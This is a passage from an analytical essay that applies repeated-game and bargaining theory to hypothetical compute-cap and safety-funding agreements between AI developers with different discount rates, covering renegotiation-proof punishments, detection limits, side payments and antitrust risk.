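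Yeung and Petrosyan call the result conditionally efficient, meaning efficient among plans that satisfy the principle in every period. It is fully efficient only if the weights never need to change. They argue that reaching an agreement at all matters more than full efficiency, because fixed weights often fail to keep every player better off than without cooperation throughout the game, as happens with the precommitment plan.

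The players need a principle that they would choose again. If two developers agreed to use the Nash solution but the impatient one later insisted on equal ratios, they would be arguing over the method instead of the caps. Yeung and Petrosyan assume that the players agree on the principle at the outset, so their procedure doesn't cover how to settle that dispute.

### When extra risk does increasing harm

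In the running example, the developers use the same amounts of compute in both kinds of breakdown, but only because each extra unit of risk does the same harm. In a linear-quadratic game, which Marín-Solano also solves, the right threat point for a momentary breakdown differs from the ordinary feedback equilibrium.

The reason is that players who expect cooperation to resume judge an extra unit of risk differently from players who expect it never to. Consider a symmetric version of his game, worked out here. Two identical developers discount at 5% a year, and the stock x fades at 5% a year. Each pays x² in harm and uᵢ² for effort uᵢ spent on removing risk. If a stock of x costs each developer Ax² in total under the deal and Bx² without one, the equilibrium conditions are

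4A² + 0.15A − 1 = 0 and 3B² + 0.15B − 1 = 0

so A is 0.48 and B is 0.55. A developer acting alone forever makes an effort of Bx, or 0.55x. During a momentary breakdown it makes an effort of only Ax, or 0.48x, because it knows that joint efforts will soon deal with any risk that it leaves behind. Under the deal, each developer makes an effort of 0.96x.

Using the ordinary feedback equilibrium as the momentary threat would therefore overstate how careful the developers would be during a dispute. This could change which developer gets better terms when they are not identical. The form of the payoffs also matters. Marín-Solano reports that in an earlier resource model, the two kinds of breakdown led to the same behavior when utility was logarithmic, but not with other power functions.

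The two bargaining solutions also become much harder to calculate outside the linear-quadratic game that Marín-Solano solves. In that game, every party's weight under the permanent threat changes with the stock in the same proportion, so the ratio of the weights stays fixed and simple rules still work. In more general versions, the ratio depends on the stock. An agreement between developers would then need a cap that varied with the measured level of risk in a complicated way, and the developers would have more to argue about at each renegotiation. Marín-Solano expects the rules under a momentary threat to be complicated too.

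### Investing in a better fallback

If a deal can reopen at any moment, a developer gains by appearing able to do well if the deal collapses, even if it never does collapse. *Recursive Bargaining with Endogenous Threats* (2016) models a partner who can spend effort outside a partnership to attract better offers. A competitive outside offer leads to a renegotiation and gives that partner a larger share of the surplus, immediately and in the future. In every period, the partner must choose between adding to the surplus and improving its position in later talks.

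Something similar would happen in the running example if the impatient developer prepared a product that it could sell only when no agreement was in force. Suppose the product would earn 0.05 a year during a breakdown. Under the momentary threat, the option to sell it would force the patient developer to offer better terms, raising the impatient developer's yearly gain from the deal from 0.13 to 0.15. The impatient developer would therefore pay up to about 0.02 a year to keep a product that it never sold. The patient developer's yearly gain would fall from 0.69 to 0.58, a loss more than five times as large as its rival's increase.

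The patient developer might respond by making the deal depend on limits to such preparations, or by preparing a product of its own. Miller and Watson model repeated relationships in which the players renegotiate in every period. They conclude that whether players can sustain cooperation depends on how they would behave if they disagreed. In their theory, players who fail to agree may play badly until the next negotiation, and that prospect influences what they agree on. A developer would therefore want to know both how much compute its rival uses under the agreement and how much the rival could start using the day after talks failed.

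## Punishing a breach when the punishment can be renegotiated

In the bargain under a momentary threat, the impatient developer gains 0.13 a year compared with having no deal. It would gain 0.21 a year if it secretly went back to 0.30 units while the patient developer kept to its cap. To prevent this, the agreement has to ensure that a breach loses the developer more later than it gains now.

In a smaller game with easier arithmetic, each developer either complies with a compute cap or races in each period. The payoffs are invented, and each cell lists the patient developer's payoff first.

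| | Impatient developer complies | Impatient developer races |
|---|---|---|
| Patient developer complies | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Patient developer races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the two developers play only once, each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and each gets a payoff of 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If they play repeatedly, each can base its choice on what the other did before.

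### How soon a breach has to come to light

Suppose both developers comply until one of them races, after which both race forever. Complying is worth 3/(1 − δᵢ) to developer i, where δᵢ is its discount factor for one period. A breach earns 5 once and 1 in every later period. Multiplying both sides by 1 − δᵢ, complying is at least as good if

3 ≥ 5(1 − δᵢ) + δᵢ, which means δᵢ ≥ 0.5

A period in this game is the time for which a breach goes unanswered. If the other developer takes T years to discover a breach and respond, then δᵢ = e^(−ρᵢT), and the condition becomes

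T ≤ ln 2/ρᵢ

This gives 2.8 years for the impatient developer and 13.9 years for the patient one. These times are calculated for this example, but the threshold follows from a standard argument about repeated games.

Each developer must meet the condition separately, so one side's patience can't make up for the other's impatience. The patient developer has to detect a breach by its impatient rival within 2.8 years, while the rival could take more than a decade to detect a breach by the patient developer. If the inspection budget is limited, most of it should therefore go toward inspecting the impatient developer, which may resent this.

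The limits shrink if cheating is more profitable. If a lone breach earned 9 instead of 5, the required discount factor would be 0.75, and the limits would fall to about 1.2 and 5.8 years. They also shrink if a developer becomes less patient after signing. A funding crisis that raised the impatient developer's discount rate to 40% would cut its limit to 1.7 years, so inspections that were frequent enough at signing might become too infrequent.

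The discount rate that matters is that of whoever decides whether to cheat. Obara and Zincenko (2017), in *Collusion and heterogeneity of firms*, point out that managers may discount future profits differently even when their firms face the same cost of capital. A rival would find this hard to observe. *Faking patience with tacit collusion* models two firms that don't know each other's discount factors, in a market where the incentive to collude varies. A moderately patient firm has a reason to pretend to be patient and then cheat, which can delay or prevent collusion when firms strongly believe that their rivals are patient. A developer may want to seem impatient during negotiations to get better terms, then patient once the agreement is in force so that its rival inspects less often.

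### Why the parties might cancel a punishment

Permanent racing gives each developer 1 per period, while the agreement it is meant to enforce gives each 3. Once racing began, both would want to renegotiate and return to 3 each. If both expect this, the threat of permanent racing won't deter either from breaching the agreement.

In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, Farrell and Maskin (1989) set out the conditions a punishment must meet to survive renegotiation. They begin with subgame-perfect agreements, which specify what each player does after every possible history and under which no player would gain by deviating alone at any point. Permanent racing is subgame perfect because racing is the best reply to racing.

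An agreement of this kind is weakly renegotiation-proof if it never puts the players in a position that is strictly worse for both than another position it could put them in. An agreement that punishes a breach with permanent racing fails this test. It gives each player 3 per period before a breach and 1 afterwards, so after a breach both would rather restart it from the beginning.

The test is weak because it checks only whether both players would prefer another part of the same agreement. A plan to race forever from the first day passes, since it contains nothing better to return to. Farrell and Maskin therefore also define a strong version, under which no other weakly renegotiation-proof agreement may offer both players more at any point. In some games, no agreement meets this version.

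### Making the offender pay the victim

The test rules out punishments that hurt both players, but it allows those that hurt the offender and benefit the victim. In the compute-cap game, the offender can do penance by complying for a fixed number of periods while the victim races. The offender gets 0 and the victim gets 5 in each of those periods, and then both comply again. If the offender races during its penance, the penance starts over.

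A penance of n periods works only if the offender passes two checks.

1. It must prefer complying to a breach. A breach earns 5, then nothing for n periods, then 3 in every later period, so the condition is 3 ≥ 5(1 − δᵢ) + 3δᵢ^(n+1).
2. It must prefer serving the penance to refusing. Since the victim is already racing, refusal earns only 1, and the offender then faces the full penance again. The condition is 3δᵢⁿ ≥ 1.

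| Periods of penance | Discount factor needed to deter a breach | Discount factor needed to serve the penance | Factor needed for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

One period of punishment deters only fairly patient developers, and three periods are so harsh that many offenders would refuse to serve them. Two periods work best, requiring a discount factor of at least about 0.58, compared with 0.5 for permanent racing. The patient developer must then detect a breach by its rival within 2.2 years, rather than the 2.8 allowed under permanent racing, and the impatient developer has 11 years rather than 13.9.

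The offender would like to cancel its penance, but the victim would refuse because it gets a payoff of 5 during the penance and only 3 when both comply. At any point in the agreement, moving to a different point would make at least one developer worse off, so the scheme is weakly renegotiation-proof.

The threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.58 only because the penance lasts a whole number of periods. In this example, a penance of about 1.6 periods would bring it back to 0.5. According to Farrell and Maskin, Eric van Damme showed in 1989 that renegotiation does not raise the threshold in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

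If a penance can have any length, the impatient developer would serve at most 4.4 years and the patient one at most 22. The shortest penance that deters a breach depends on how long detection takes. If detection takes a year, about ten months is enough to deter the impatient developer and about eight months the patient one. If it takes two years, the impatient developer needs about 2.3 years and the patient one about 1.5. Deterring the impatient developer thus takes a longer penance, although the longest it would serve is much shorter. When detection takes 2.8 years, the shortest penance that deters the impatient developer is 4.4 years, which is also the longest it would serve.

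The running example allows penances too. If the impatient developer breached the bargain under a momentary threat, it could go back to its cap while the patient developer returned to 0.10 units for a while. The patient developer would then gain 1.08 a year over having no deal, up from 0.69, so it would not want to end the penance early. The impatient developer would be 0.09 a year worse off than without a deal, and would accept this only to get back to the agreement.

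Penance doesn't work this well in every market. Farrell and Maskin's general theorem requires a punishment for each player under which the offender earns less than under the agreement, even with its best reply, and the other player earns at least as much as before. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found an error in the proof and repaired it with slightly stronger conditions. The penances described here don't depend on the theorem, because each can be checked directly.

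### When both sides would rather postpone the penance

Farrell and Maskin assume that the players share a discount factor. If the players' discount factors differ, an impatient offender and a patient victim may both want to postpone the penance.

Suppose the impatient developer owes a penance of one year. If it serves the penance immediately, it loses 2.65 in present value and the patient developer gains 1.95. The impatient developer could propose to serve 14 months instead, starting in two years. It would then lose only 1.84 and the patient developer would gain 2.05, so both would agree. Two years later, they would have the same reason to postpone the penance again. If they always did, the impatient developer would never serve it, and the threat of a penance would not deter a breach.

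The penance is still weakly renegotiation-proof despite this calculation, because the weak test covers only what the original agreement contains, and that agreement contains no postponed penance. The problem arises only when the impatient developer is the offender. If the patient developer were the offender, its impatient victim would demand far more for delaying the benefits than the patient developer would offer.

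The victim can avoid the trap by refusing to believe the offender's promise. In the model of *Reneging and Renegotiation*, players are likely to distrust the later promises of anyone who has cheated. This distrust allows much more cooperation in some games than Farrell and Maskin's approach does, but in others it rules out efficient outcomes however patient the players are. It seems sensible for a patient developer to insist that any penance start immediately, since its rival can always offer attractive terms for a delay.

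### Trading early gains for later ones

The same difference in patience can make an agreement more valuable before anyone cheats. *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences* (Lehrer and Pauzner, 1999) shows that two players with different discount factors can both gain by trading payoffs over time, so they can typically reach combinations of payoffs that no mixture of the one-period outcomes would give them. Fujishige and Chen (2013) add that a longer horizon generally widens the range of payoffs they can reach.

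Suppose the agreement lets the impatient developer race alone in the first year. In return, the patient developer may race alone for three years, beginning ten years after signing. Both comply in all other years. The impatient developer gains 1.25 in present value and the patient one gains 0.45, relative to what they would get if both always complied. Both gain even though their combined payoff is 5 instead of 6 in each year when only one races.

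The impatient developer has to be willing to repay when the tenth year comes. If it repays, it gets nothing for three years and then 3 a year, which is worth as much to it as a steady 1.42 a year. If it refuses and both race forever, it gets 1 a year, so it will repay. It would not agree to repay for more than 4.4 years in a row, however much it had received at the start.

The impatient developer will also be tempted to cheat shortly before the repayment begins, when it has less to gain from continuing to cooperate. To deter this, the patient developer would have to detect a breach within about nine months, compared with 2.8 years under an agreement that required both to comply all the time. The trade is therefore worth making only if the developers can monitor each other closely.

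Lehrer and Pauzner find that many trades can't be sustained in equilibrium, no matter how patient the players are, even though both players would do better overall than by protecting themselves alone. More patience doesn't help because, if both developers' discount rates were halved, a plan could make its early and late phases twice as long, and the impatient developer would eventually face the same choice. The precommitment plan is an extreme case, because it leaves the impatient developer with almost nothing in the later years.

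More limited trades of this kind appear in models of price cartels. In *Collusive Price Leadership Among Firms with Different Discount Factors*, Liu (2024) derives a path on which the less patient firms start with the largest market share and gradually give it up to the more patient firms.

### A larger share for the impatient party

A simpler way to keep an impatient party in a deal is to give it a permanently larger share. Harrington (1989), in *Collusion among asymmetric firms*, studies price cartels whose members have different discount factors. Andersson (2006), in *Bargaining in Collusive Markets*, studies the same kind of cartel and derives the share each firm needs.

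Two firms sell an identical product at the monopoly price and divide the customers between them. A firm that undercuts the price slightly takes every customer for one period, after which a price war leaves both firms with no profit. If the monopoly profit is 1 and firm i's share is sᵢ, the firm will keep to the agreed price if

sᵢ/(1 − δᵢ) ≥ 1, which means sᵢ ≥ 1 − δᵢ

With discount factors of 0.8 and 0.3, the patient firm needs at least 20% of the market and the impatient one at least 70%. An equal split fails because the impatient firm would undercut, but a split that gives the patient firm 25% and the impatient firm 75% holds. Since the shares can't add up to more than 100%, a split can hold only if the two discount factors add up to at least 1.

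Unequal market shares can make up for slow detection. If a patient firm discounts at 5% and its rival at 25%, an equal split holds only if the patient firm can detect undercutting by the rival within 2.8 years. The rival has 13.9 years to detect undercutting by the patient firm. If the patient firm accepts about a quarter of the market, each firm has about 5.6 years to detect undercutting by the other.

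Firms might not agree on a market split that keeps them from cheating. According to Andersson, Harrington's firms bargain to equal shares whenever both discount factors are above 0.5. In Andersson's model, the firms make alternating offers. Impatience weakens a firm's bargaining position, but it also raises the share the firm needs to keep to the agreement, and its rival has to concede that share. With discount factors of 0.8 and 0.3, ordinary alternating offers would give the more patient firm 92% of the market if it made the first offer. In Andersson's model it gets 30%, because the other firm would cheat if the patient firm got more.

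The rule that a party needs a share of at least one minus its discount factor applies to price cartels, where a cheater takes the whole market even if its official share is tiny. It doesn't apply to compute quotas, because a developer that exceeds its quota gains only the value of the extra compute, and its rival still earns revenue. In the running example, though, a larger allocation still makes an impatient party easier to deter. The figures below assume that a cheater returns to its uncooperative amount and that the agreement ends permanently once the cheating is discovered.

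| Deal | Impatient developer's share of compute | Longest detection time, impatient developer | Longest detection time, patient developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cuts of 31% | 75% | 2.1 years | 54 years |
| Bargain under a momentary threat | 84% | 3.7 years | 21 years |
| Bargain under a permanent threat | 89% | 6.4 years | 8.5 years |

As the impatient developer gets more of the compute, it has less to gain by cheating and more to lose. The patient developer's temptation grows, but it can still resist it because it cares so much about the years after a breach is discovered. If a breach takes three years to detect, equal percentage cuts will fail, but either of the two bargains could hold.

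Renegotiation limits unequal shares more severely in a price cartel than under a compute cap. Farrell and Maskin show that if two firms with the same discount factor compete on price and can renegotiate, each needs almost a third of the monopoly profit, so a 25% share is too small. Their result doesn't establish whether 25% is enough when the firms' discount factors differ. The limit is stricter in a price cartel because a victim can't easily profit from punishing a rival on price. If the victim sets a fixed price that would earn it money, the offender can charge slightly less and take the customers. Under a compute cap, the victim profits from its own extra compute, and the offender can't take that revenue by undercutting it.

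These conditions concern cheating, which may not be the greatest danger to an agreement. Levenstein and Suslow (2002, quoted in Andersson) concluded from a survey of cartels that bargaining problems were much more likely than secret cheating to undermine collusion. Bargaining problems ended about a quarter of the cartel episodes.

### Inspections that make mistakes

The detection limits assume that the developers eventually discover every breach and never mistake compliance for cheating. Suppose instead that an inspection each period raises an alarm with probability m if a developer has breached and probability f if it hasn't, and that any alarm leads to permanent racing. The condition δᵢ ≥ 0.5 then becomes

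δᵢ ≥ 1/(1 + m − 2f)

False alarms reduce the value of staying honest and also make an alarm less informative. With yearly inspections and a 5% false alarm rate, inspectors must catch at least 38% of the impatient developer's breaches but only 15% of the patient one's. If the combined chance of a false alarm about either developer is 5% each year, the agreement will last only 20 years on average, even if nobody cheats.

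After a false alarm, penance does much less harm than permanent racing. It temporarily reduces the developers' combined payoff from 6 to 5, while permanent racing reduces it to 2 in every later period. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007), in *Collusion under monitoring of sales*, reach a related result for cartels whose members can see each other's sales but not their prices. In the class of markets they study, punishments that treat all firms alike can't sustain any collusion, but collusion can work if firms that sell more than their quotas compensate those that sell less.

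An AI agreement could use the same principle if inspectors could measure compute but not prove intent. A developer that appeared to have exceeded its cap would accept a lower cap for a time, whether or not it had meant to cheat. Developers would still have a reason to dispute the measurements.

### A known end date or a decisive breach

If both developers know when the game ends, they have nothing to lose by racing in the last period. Since they will race then whatever happens, the threat of doing so can't deter a breach in the period before, so they race in that one too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the first. A ten-year agreement could therefore fail at the start if nothing the developers value depends on how they behave at the end.

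An uncertain end date is less harmful because it works like a higher discount rate. If the game ends at a hazard rate of 20% per year, and payoffs then stop for both developers, the patient developer's detection limit falls from 13.9 to 2.8 years and the impatient developer's falls from 2.8 to 1.5 years.

In AI development, however, the event that ends the game may also reward a breach. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that choose between a baseline and an accelerated pace in each round. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking on most economic and military tasks, arrives with a fixed probability in each round, and its arrival ends the game. The country that develops it gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. Both also lose c if either was accelerating at the time.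 A country that accelerates alone is more likely to develop AGI first.

Their condition for cooperation under permanent punishment makes it possible to add such a prize to the compute-cap game. Suppose a country that accelerates alone wins 70% of the time. If AGI has a 20% chance of arriving in each round, cooperation holds as long as the prize gap, A − B, is less than 120 + 25c. If the chance is 50%, c must be more than a tenth of the gap. A country that expects AGI soon will therefore keep to the slower pace only if it also fears the consequences of rushing. The model gives both countries the same beliefs and has no separate discount rates, so it can't show how a difference in patience would affect cooperation.

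A short calculation suggests that patience would not help much if one breach could settle the race. Suppose a breach lasts too briefly to earn anything by itself, but has a probability k of winning its author Z a year forever. If it fails, both developers race forever and get 1 a year. Compliance is worth 3 a year, so cheating pays whenever

k(Z − 1) > 2

The discount rate doesn't appear, because the prize and the benefits of the agreement both last forever. If the prize is worth 50 a year, a 5% chance of winning is enough to make both developers cheat. A penance can't deter them either, since a developer that has won no longer needs its rival's cooperation. Faster detection could still help by reducing k, if the other developer can counter a breach before it succeeds.

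## Shared safety spending and side payments

Developers can also reduce a shared risk by funding safety research that all of them can use. They then have less need to police each other's compute, but they still disagree about timing because much of the benefit comes years after they pay.

### Safety knowledge as a shared stock

Let K be the stock of safety knowledge, such as tested methods for monitoring AI agents. Developer i adds cᵢ units of research a year, and 5% of the stock becomes outdated each year:

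dK/dt = c₁ + c₂ − 0.05 K

Each developer gains K a year, regardless of who paid for the research. Developer i pays cᵢ²/2 to contribute cᵢ, so each additional unit costs more than the last, as it would if good researchers were scarce.

Each unit of research brings a benefit that starts at 1 a year and fades at a rate of δ = 5% a year. Developer i, with discount rate ρᵢ, values that benefit at aᵢ = 1/(ρᵢ + δ), which is 10 for the patient developer and 3.3 for the impatient one. A developer that has contributed cᵢ units pays cᵢ for the next one, so acting alone it stops at cᵢ = aᵢ. If the two developers maximize their joint payoff, weighting each equally, each contributes a₁ + a₂ = 13.3 units. That is a third more than the patient developer would contribute alone and four times what the impatient one would.

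The joint plan adds a₁ + a₂ units a year to total research. The impatient developer's yearly gain is the value of those units minus the increase in its own costs:

a₂(a₁ + a₂) − [(a₁ + a₂)² − a₂²]/2 = a₂² − a₁²/2

This is negative when a₁/a₂ is greater than √2, which means

(ρ₂ + δ)/(ρ₁ + δ) > √2, or about 1.414

Equal contributions then leave the less patient developer worse off than no deal. This threshold is calculated here, not taken from a published result. The contribution rules do match those in a version of Marín-Solano's pollution game with quadratic revenue, if a contribution represents a cut in emissions below the revenue-maximizing level.

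If the patient developer discounts at 5%, the other loses once its own discount rate exceeds about 9.1%. The impatient developer's rate of 25% is far above that limit. The equal-weight compute plan had almost the same limit, but this is a coincidence, since the two models have different payoffs.

| Arrangement | Patient developer contributes | Impatient developer contributes | Patient developer's yearly gain | Impatient developer's yearly gain |
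|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 10 | 3.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal contributions | 13.3 | 13.3 | 94.4 | −38.9 |
| Two-to-one contributions | 16.7 | 8.3 | 27.8 | 9.7 |

Both developers gain if the patient one does twice as much research as its rival, at four times the cost. Among efficient plans with constant contributions, both gain only if the patient developer contributes between about 1.7 and 2.6 times as much as the other. Without a deal, it already contributes three times as much, so the impatient developer's share could rise even under a fund with very unequal contributions.

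### Funders that can save their money

*Dynamic Public Good Provision under Time Preference Heterogeneity* (Trammell 2024) studies funders who can save their contributions and spend them later, which developers in the model above cannot do. Two funders each start with a fixed budget that they can spend only on a single public good. Unspent money earns interest at a constant rate. The benefit at each moment depends on their combined spending, with diminishing returns. The funders differ only in their discount rates and budgets.

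In the equilibrium that Trammell considers most natural, the impatient funder pays for everything until it runs out of money, and the patient funder pays for everything afterwards. The patient funder waits because the impatient one is already spending more in the early years than the patient funder would like. Any difference in discount rates, however small, produces this pattern. If the rates are identical, the funders can divide the spending in any way.

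The arrangement favors the impatient funder. It can use up its budget quickly because it knows that the patient funder will step in rather than leave the good unfunded. Suppose that each has $100 million, that money earns 5% a year, and that benefits are logarithmic. With discount rates of 5% and 25%, Trammell's formulas give the following results, calculated here:

- If both had to fix their schedules at the same time, the impatient funder would start at $30 million a year and its money would last 7.2 years.
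- If they can respond to each other, it starts at $36 million a year and runs out after 4.7 years.
- At that point, total spending drops overnight from $14 million to $6.3 million a year.

Both funders would prefer to move some spending from just before the drop to just after it. Trammell proves that any feasible outcome that both prefer to this equilibrium can also be an equilibrium, if the funders respond to a breach by going back to spending one after the other. The patient funder has an unusual temptation to cheat by spending too little now in order to have more later.

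To keep both funders in, the agreement has to control how much of the remaining money each one holds. Either funder would prefer to leave if its share were too large. The funders can keep their shares steady by contributing in proportion to what they have left. If the impatient funder pays all the costs for a while, the patient funder's share rises.

### What a joint safety fund should expect

In the model of safety knowledge, a patient developer contributes more than its rival from the first day, but in Trammell's model the patient funder contributes nothing for years. The results differ because Trammell's funders have already set their budgets aside, so the patient one chooses between a project now and a larger one later, whereas an AI company chooses between safety research and training its next model. Trammell's results therefore apply better to philanthropies that contribute to safety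 funds than to AI companies, unless a company has irrevocably set its safety budget aside.

Trammell shows that impatient funders still spend first and patient funders later when a project brings delayed benefits, including a lower chance of human extinction, although his proof covers only funders who fix their schedules simultaneously. The permanence of a catastrophe therefore doesn't necessarily mean that safety research can't wait. But the result doesn't imply that patient funders should always wait. If a dollar of research today does more good at every future date than the same dollar, plus interest, would do if spent later, both funders prefer to spend it today. Anyone who expects dangerous AI within a few years probably thinks this is true of safety research.

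If a fund lets its members choose when to pay, the impatient ones will probably pay first and have the most influence over its early priorities. A member that pays nothing in the first years may be saving rather than free riding, but its partners can't easily tell which. If they doubt that its money will arrive, they will spend more slowly. In the example with two budgets of $100 million, an impatient funder that expected no help would spend a quarter of its remaining money each year, and the patient funder would start to contribute after 5.5 years. Compared with being trusted, this would benefit the patient funder as much as an extra 14% of funding in every year. A patient member that publicly pledges large sums for later may therefore encourage its partners to use up their own money sooner.

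Requiring everyone to pay at a minimum rate would remove this uncertainty, but it could drive away small patient members. US charitable foundations face such a minimum and must pay out at least 5% of their assets each year. In the equilibria that Trammell compares, a patient funder with a very small share of the total budget would give up nearly all of its money to escape such a rule. An impatient funder would never give up nearly as large a share of its money to escape a limit on how fast it may spend.

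Trammell also assumes that both funders know each other's preferences, can see all spending, and earn a safe return. A real fund would have several purposes, and its members could disagree partway through about how large it should be. Bowen, Georgiadis and Lambert (2019), in *Collective Choice in Dynamic Public Good Provision*, study two partners who contribute to a joint project and differ in efficiency. As the project advances, the more efficient partner's preferred project size shrinks and the less efficient partner's grows. Two developers building a shared testing facility would do well to fix its size at the start.

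### Paying the impatient developer to accept a cap

A side payment can also make the equal-weight compute plan worthwhile for both developers. The patient developer gains 2.21 a year from the plan and the impatient one loses 0.55, so both do better than with no deal if the patient developer pays the other between 0.55 and 2.21 a year. A payment of 1.38 would give each a net gain of 0.83 and replace almost all of the revenue the impatient developer gives up.

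Both developers gain more with side payments than in the bargain under a momentary threat, where they gain 0.69 and 0.13 without payments. Their total compute use also falls from 0.228 units to 0.150, because the patient developer no longer has to reward its rival with compute.

These figures assume that a unit of payoff is worth the same amount of money to each developer. The plan must also produce a surplus. Marín-Solano notes that side payments can keep everyone in a deal when the parties share a discount rate, because maximizing their joint payoff can't leave them with less in total than they would have without cooperating. This isn't guaranteed when their rates differ, but the equal-weight compute plan has a surplus of 1.66 in every year.

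### Scheduling the payments

Even if the total payment looks fair at signing, one party may still want to leave the agreement before it has been paid. The mathematician Leon Petrosyan, who introduced the idea of a time-consistent cooperative solution in 1977, developed a way to schedule payments that prevents this, called a payoff distribution procedure or imputation distribution procedure.

The parties first agree on a rule for dividing the benefits of cooperation. Let ξᵢ(t) be the amount that the rule would give party i, valued at date t, if they applied it afresh on that date. With a discount rate of ρ, party i should then receive income at the rate

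βᵢ(t) = ρ ξᵢ(t) − dξᵢ/dt

The first term is a year's interest on what the party is still owed, and the second is the amount by which that debt falls over the year. If a party is owed 100, the discount rate is 5%, and the debt is falling by 3 a year, it should receive 8 a year. The remaining payments are then always worth exactly what the rule would award in new talks. If the rule always gives each party at least its no-deal payoff, no party would gain by ending the agreement. The party's own earnings count towards βᵢ, and a side payment covers the difference.

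*Time-consistency* (Petrosyan 2015) gives an example with four players who move in turn. Each can stop the game and take 5, leaving the others with nothing, or pass. If all four pass, each gets 3. The group does better with this total of 12 than with 5, but the first player would stop immediately. Petrosyan divides the total according to the Shapley value, a standard rule based on what each player adds to every possible coalition, and recalculates the shares after each move. The resulting payments are as follows, with a minus sign where a player has to pay.

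| Stage | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 passes | 5.17 | −3.67 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| Player 2 passes | 0.58 | 4.42 | −5.00 | 0 |
| Player 3 passes | −0.42 | −0.42 | 6.08 | −5.25 |
| Player 4 passes | −1.58 | −1.58 | −1.58 | 4.75 |
| End of the game | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The schedule pays players when they would otherwise be tempted to stop. For example, Player 3 receives 6.08 when it passes and ends up with 7.50 from that point on, compared with 5 if it stops. With these payments, it is an equilibrium for every player to pass.

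The same player has to pay 5.75 before its turn comes, which would be impossible for a developer short of cash. *Cooperation enforcing in multistage multicriteria game*, a paper on games in which players have several goals, offers a payment schedule designed to avoid negative payments.

Wu and colleagues use Petrosyan's approach in their pollution game to keep a player in the agreement who doesn't mind pollution and would otherwise emit as much as possible. That player has to receive at least what it would earn by leaving while the other two kept cooperating. Such a player resembles an extreme version of the impatient developer.

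None of these models includes players with different discount rates. Petrosyan's example has no discounting, and Wu and colleagues use one rate for all three players. Yeung's *Subgame Consistent Cooperative Solutions in Stochastic Differential Games with Asynchronous Horizons* allows players to enter and leave at different dates but also gives them a common rate.

In the running example, the formula works with two rates if the developers divide each year's surplus. Each developer gains 0.83 a year, which is worth 16.6 today to the patient one and 3.3 to the impatient one. Annual interest on those amounts, at 5% and 25% respectively, is 0.83 each, for a total of the 1.66 available.

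It fails if they divide the total present value instead. The plan is worth 44.2 to the patient developer and −2.2 to the impatient one, so dividing the total equally would give each 21. The formula would then require gains of 1.05 and 5.25 a year, which add up to nearly four times the surplus. A sharing rule for parties with different discount rates therefore has to balance the budget at each date. *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (2023) includes this requirement in its method. In every state of the game, a player's payment is its fair share in that state minus what the joint action earns it there, and the payments sum to zero.

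Petrosyan and Zenkevich's *Conditions for Sustainable cooperation* lists time consistency as only one of three conditions for a lasting agreement, along with strategic stability and protection against irrational behavior.

### Money up front or in instalments

The impatient developer would much rather be paid at signing. A payment of 1.38 a year forever costs the patient developer 27.7 in present value but is worth only 5.5 to the impatient one, so both would prefer a single payment of 10.

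But once the impatient developer has the 10, the plan costs it 0.55 a year and it gets nothing more in return. It would leave the next day, so a patient developer that foresees this won't pay.

With instalments, the impatient developer always has a net gain of 0.83 a year to lose. It would rather stay than take the money and leave as long as each instalment covers no more than about 3.7 years. Secret cheating is also possible. If it went back to using 0.30 units while still collecting payments, it would gain 1.47 a year until someone noticed, so the patient developer would have to discover the breach within 3.3 years. (These limits are calculated for the running example and assume that the deal ends for good after a breach.)

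Paying at the end of each year is safer still for the patient developer, and its rival has good reason to trust it to pay. By refusing, the patient developer would save 1.38 once but lose a deal worth 16.6 to it. The greater danger is that it goes bankrupt or gets a new chief executive who disagrees with the deal. To reduce that risk, the patient developer could place several years' payments in escrow with an independent agent, which would release them as inspectors confirmed that the impatient developer was respecting its cap. If the escrow account earns 5%, this arrangement costs nothing to a developer that discounts at 5%.

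A deposit from the impatient developer is much more expensive. A developer that discounts at 25% loses a fifth of the deposit's value every year if the money earns 5% in a locked account. Suppose it received the lump sum of 10 and posted a permanent deposit that it would forfeit by leaving. The interest would have to cover its loss of 0.55 a year, so the deposit would have to be at least 11.1. The impatient developer would hand over more than it had received, and the interest would in effect be an instalment.

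Paying something at signing can still make sense if the developer is impatient because it might run out of money. If an early payment made bankruptcy less likely and so cut the developer's effective discount rate from 25% to 15%, the yearly payment it needed to accept the equal-weight plan would fall from 0.55 to 0.27. Grant-makers already split some payments. The Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant*, for example, may pay for longer or more expensive projects in tranches.

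### Compute, access and safety results as payment

Developers that can't or won't exchange cash could compensate each other with computing time instead. It works well for instalments because it is easy to measure and to stop. But if the recipient uses it to train more powerful models, it adds to the risk. In the running example, each extra unit of compute does the patient developer 10 units of harm, whoever provides it. Compute restricted to safety testing avoids this problem, although it frees the recipient's own chips for other work.

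The patient developer could instead give its rival access to an unreleased model. It can withdraw access as easily as it can stop a payment, but by then the rival may have learned enough to improve its own models. The running example leaves out this risk because neither developer in it cares about being ahead.

A developer gives up little by sharing a safety result, since it can still use the result itself. But it can't take the result back, so sharing has the same weakness as paying up front. A steady supply of new results therefore holds a deal together better than one large disclosure. An impatient developer will put little value on research that won't be useful for ten years, but will want to know immediately about a weakness that attackers could exploit this month. AI companies already exchange some information about such weaknesses through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body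 that published a progress update on sharing threats and vulnerabilities in February 2026.

### Competition law

The law firm Holland & Knight's warning about pacing agreements applies more strongly when one developer pays another. If the patient developer paid its rival to cut its compute by three quarters, a court might view this as paying a competitor to produce less. The US Supreme Court ruled on a similar arrangement in *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), holding that a drug company's large payment to a potential competitor for delaying its product can violate antitrust law, even as part of a patent settlement.

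Arguing that the deal makes AI safer may not help much against an antitrust challenge. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because antitrust law doesn't let competitors decide for themselves that competition is harmful.

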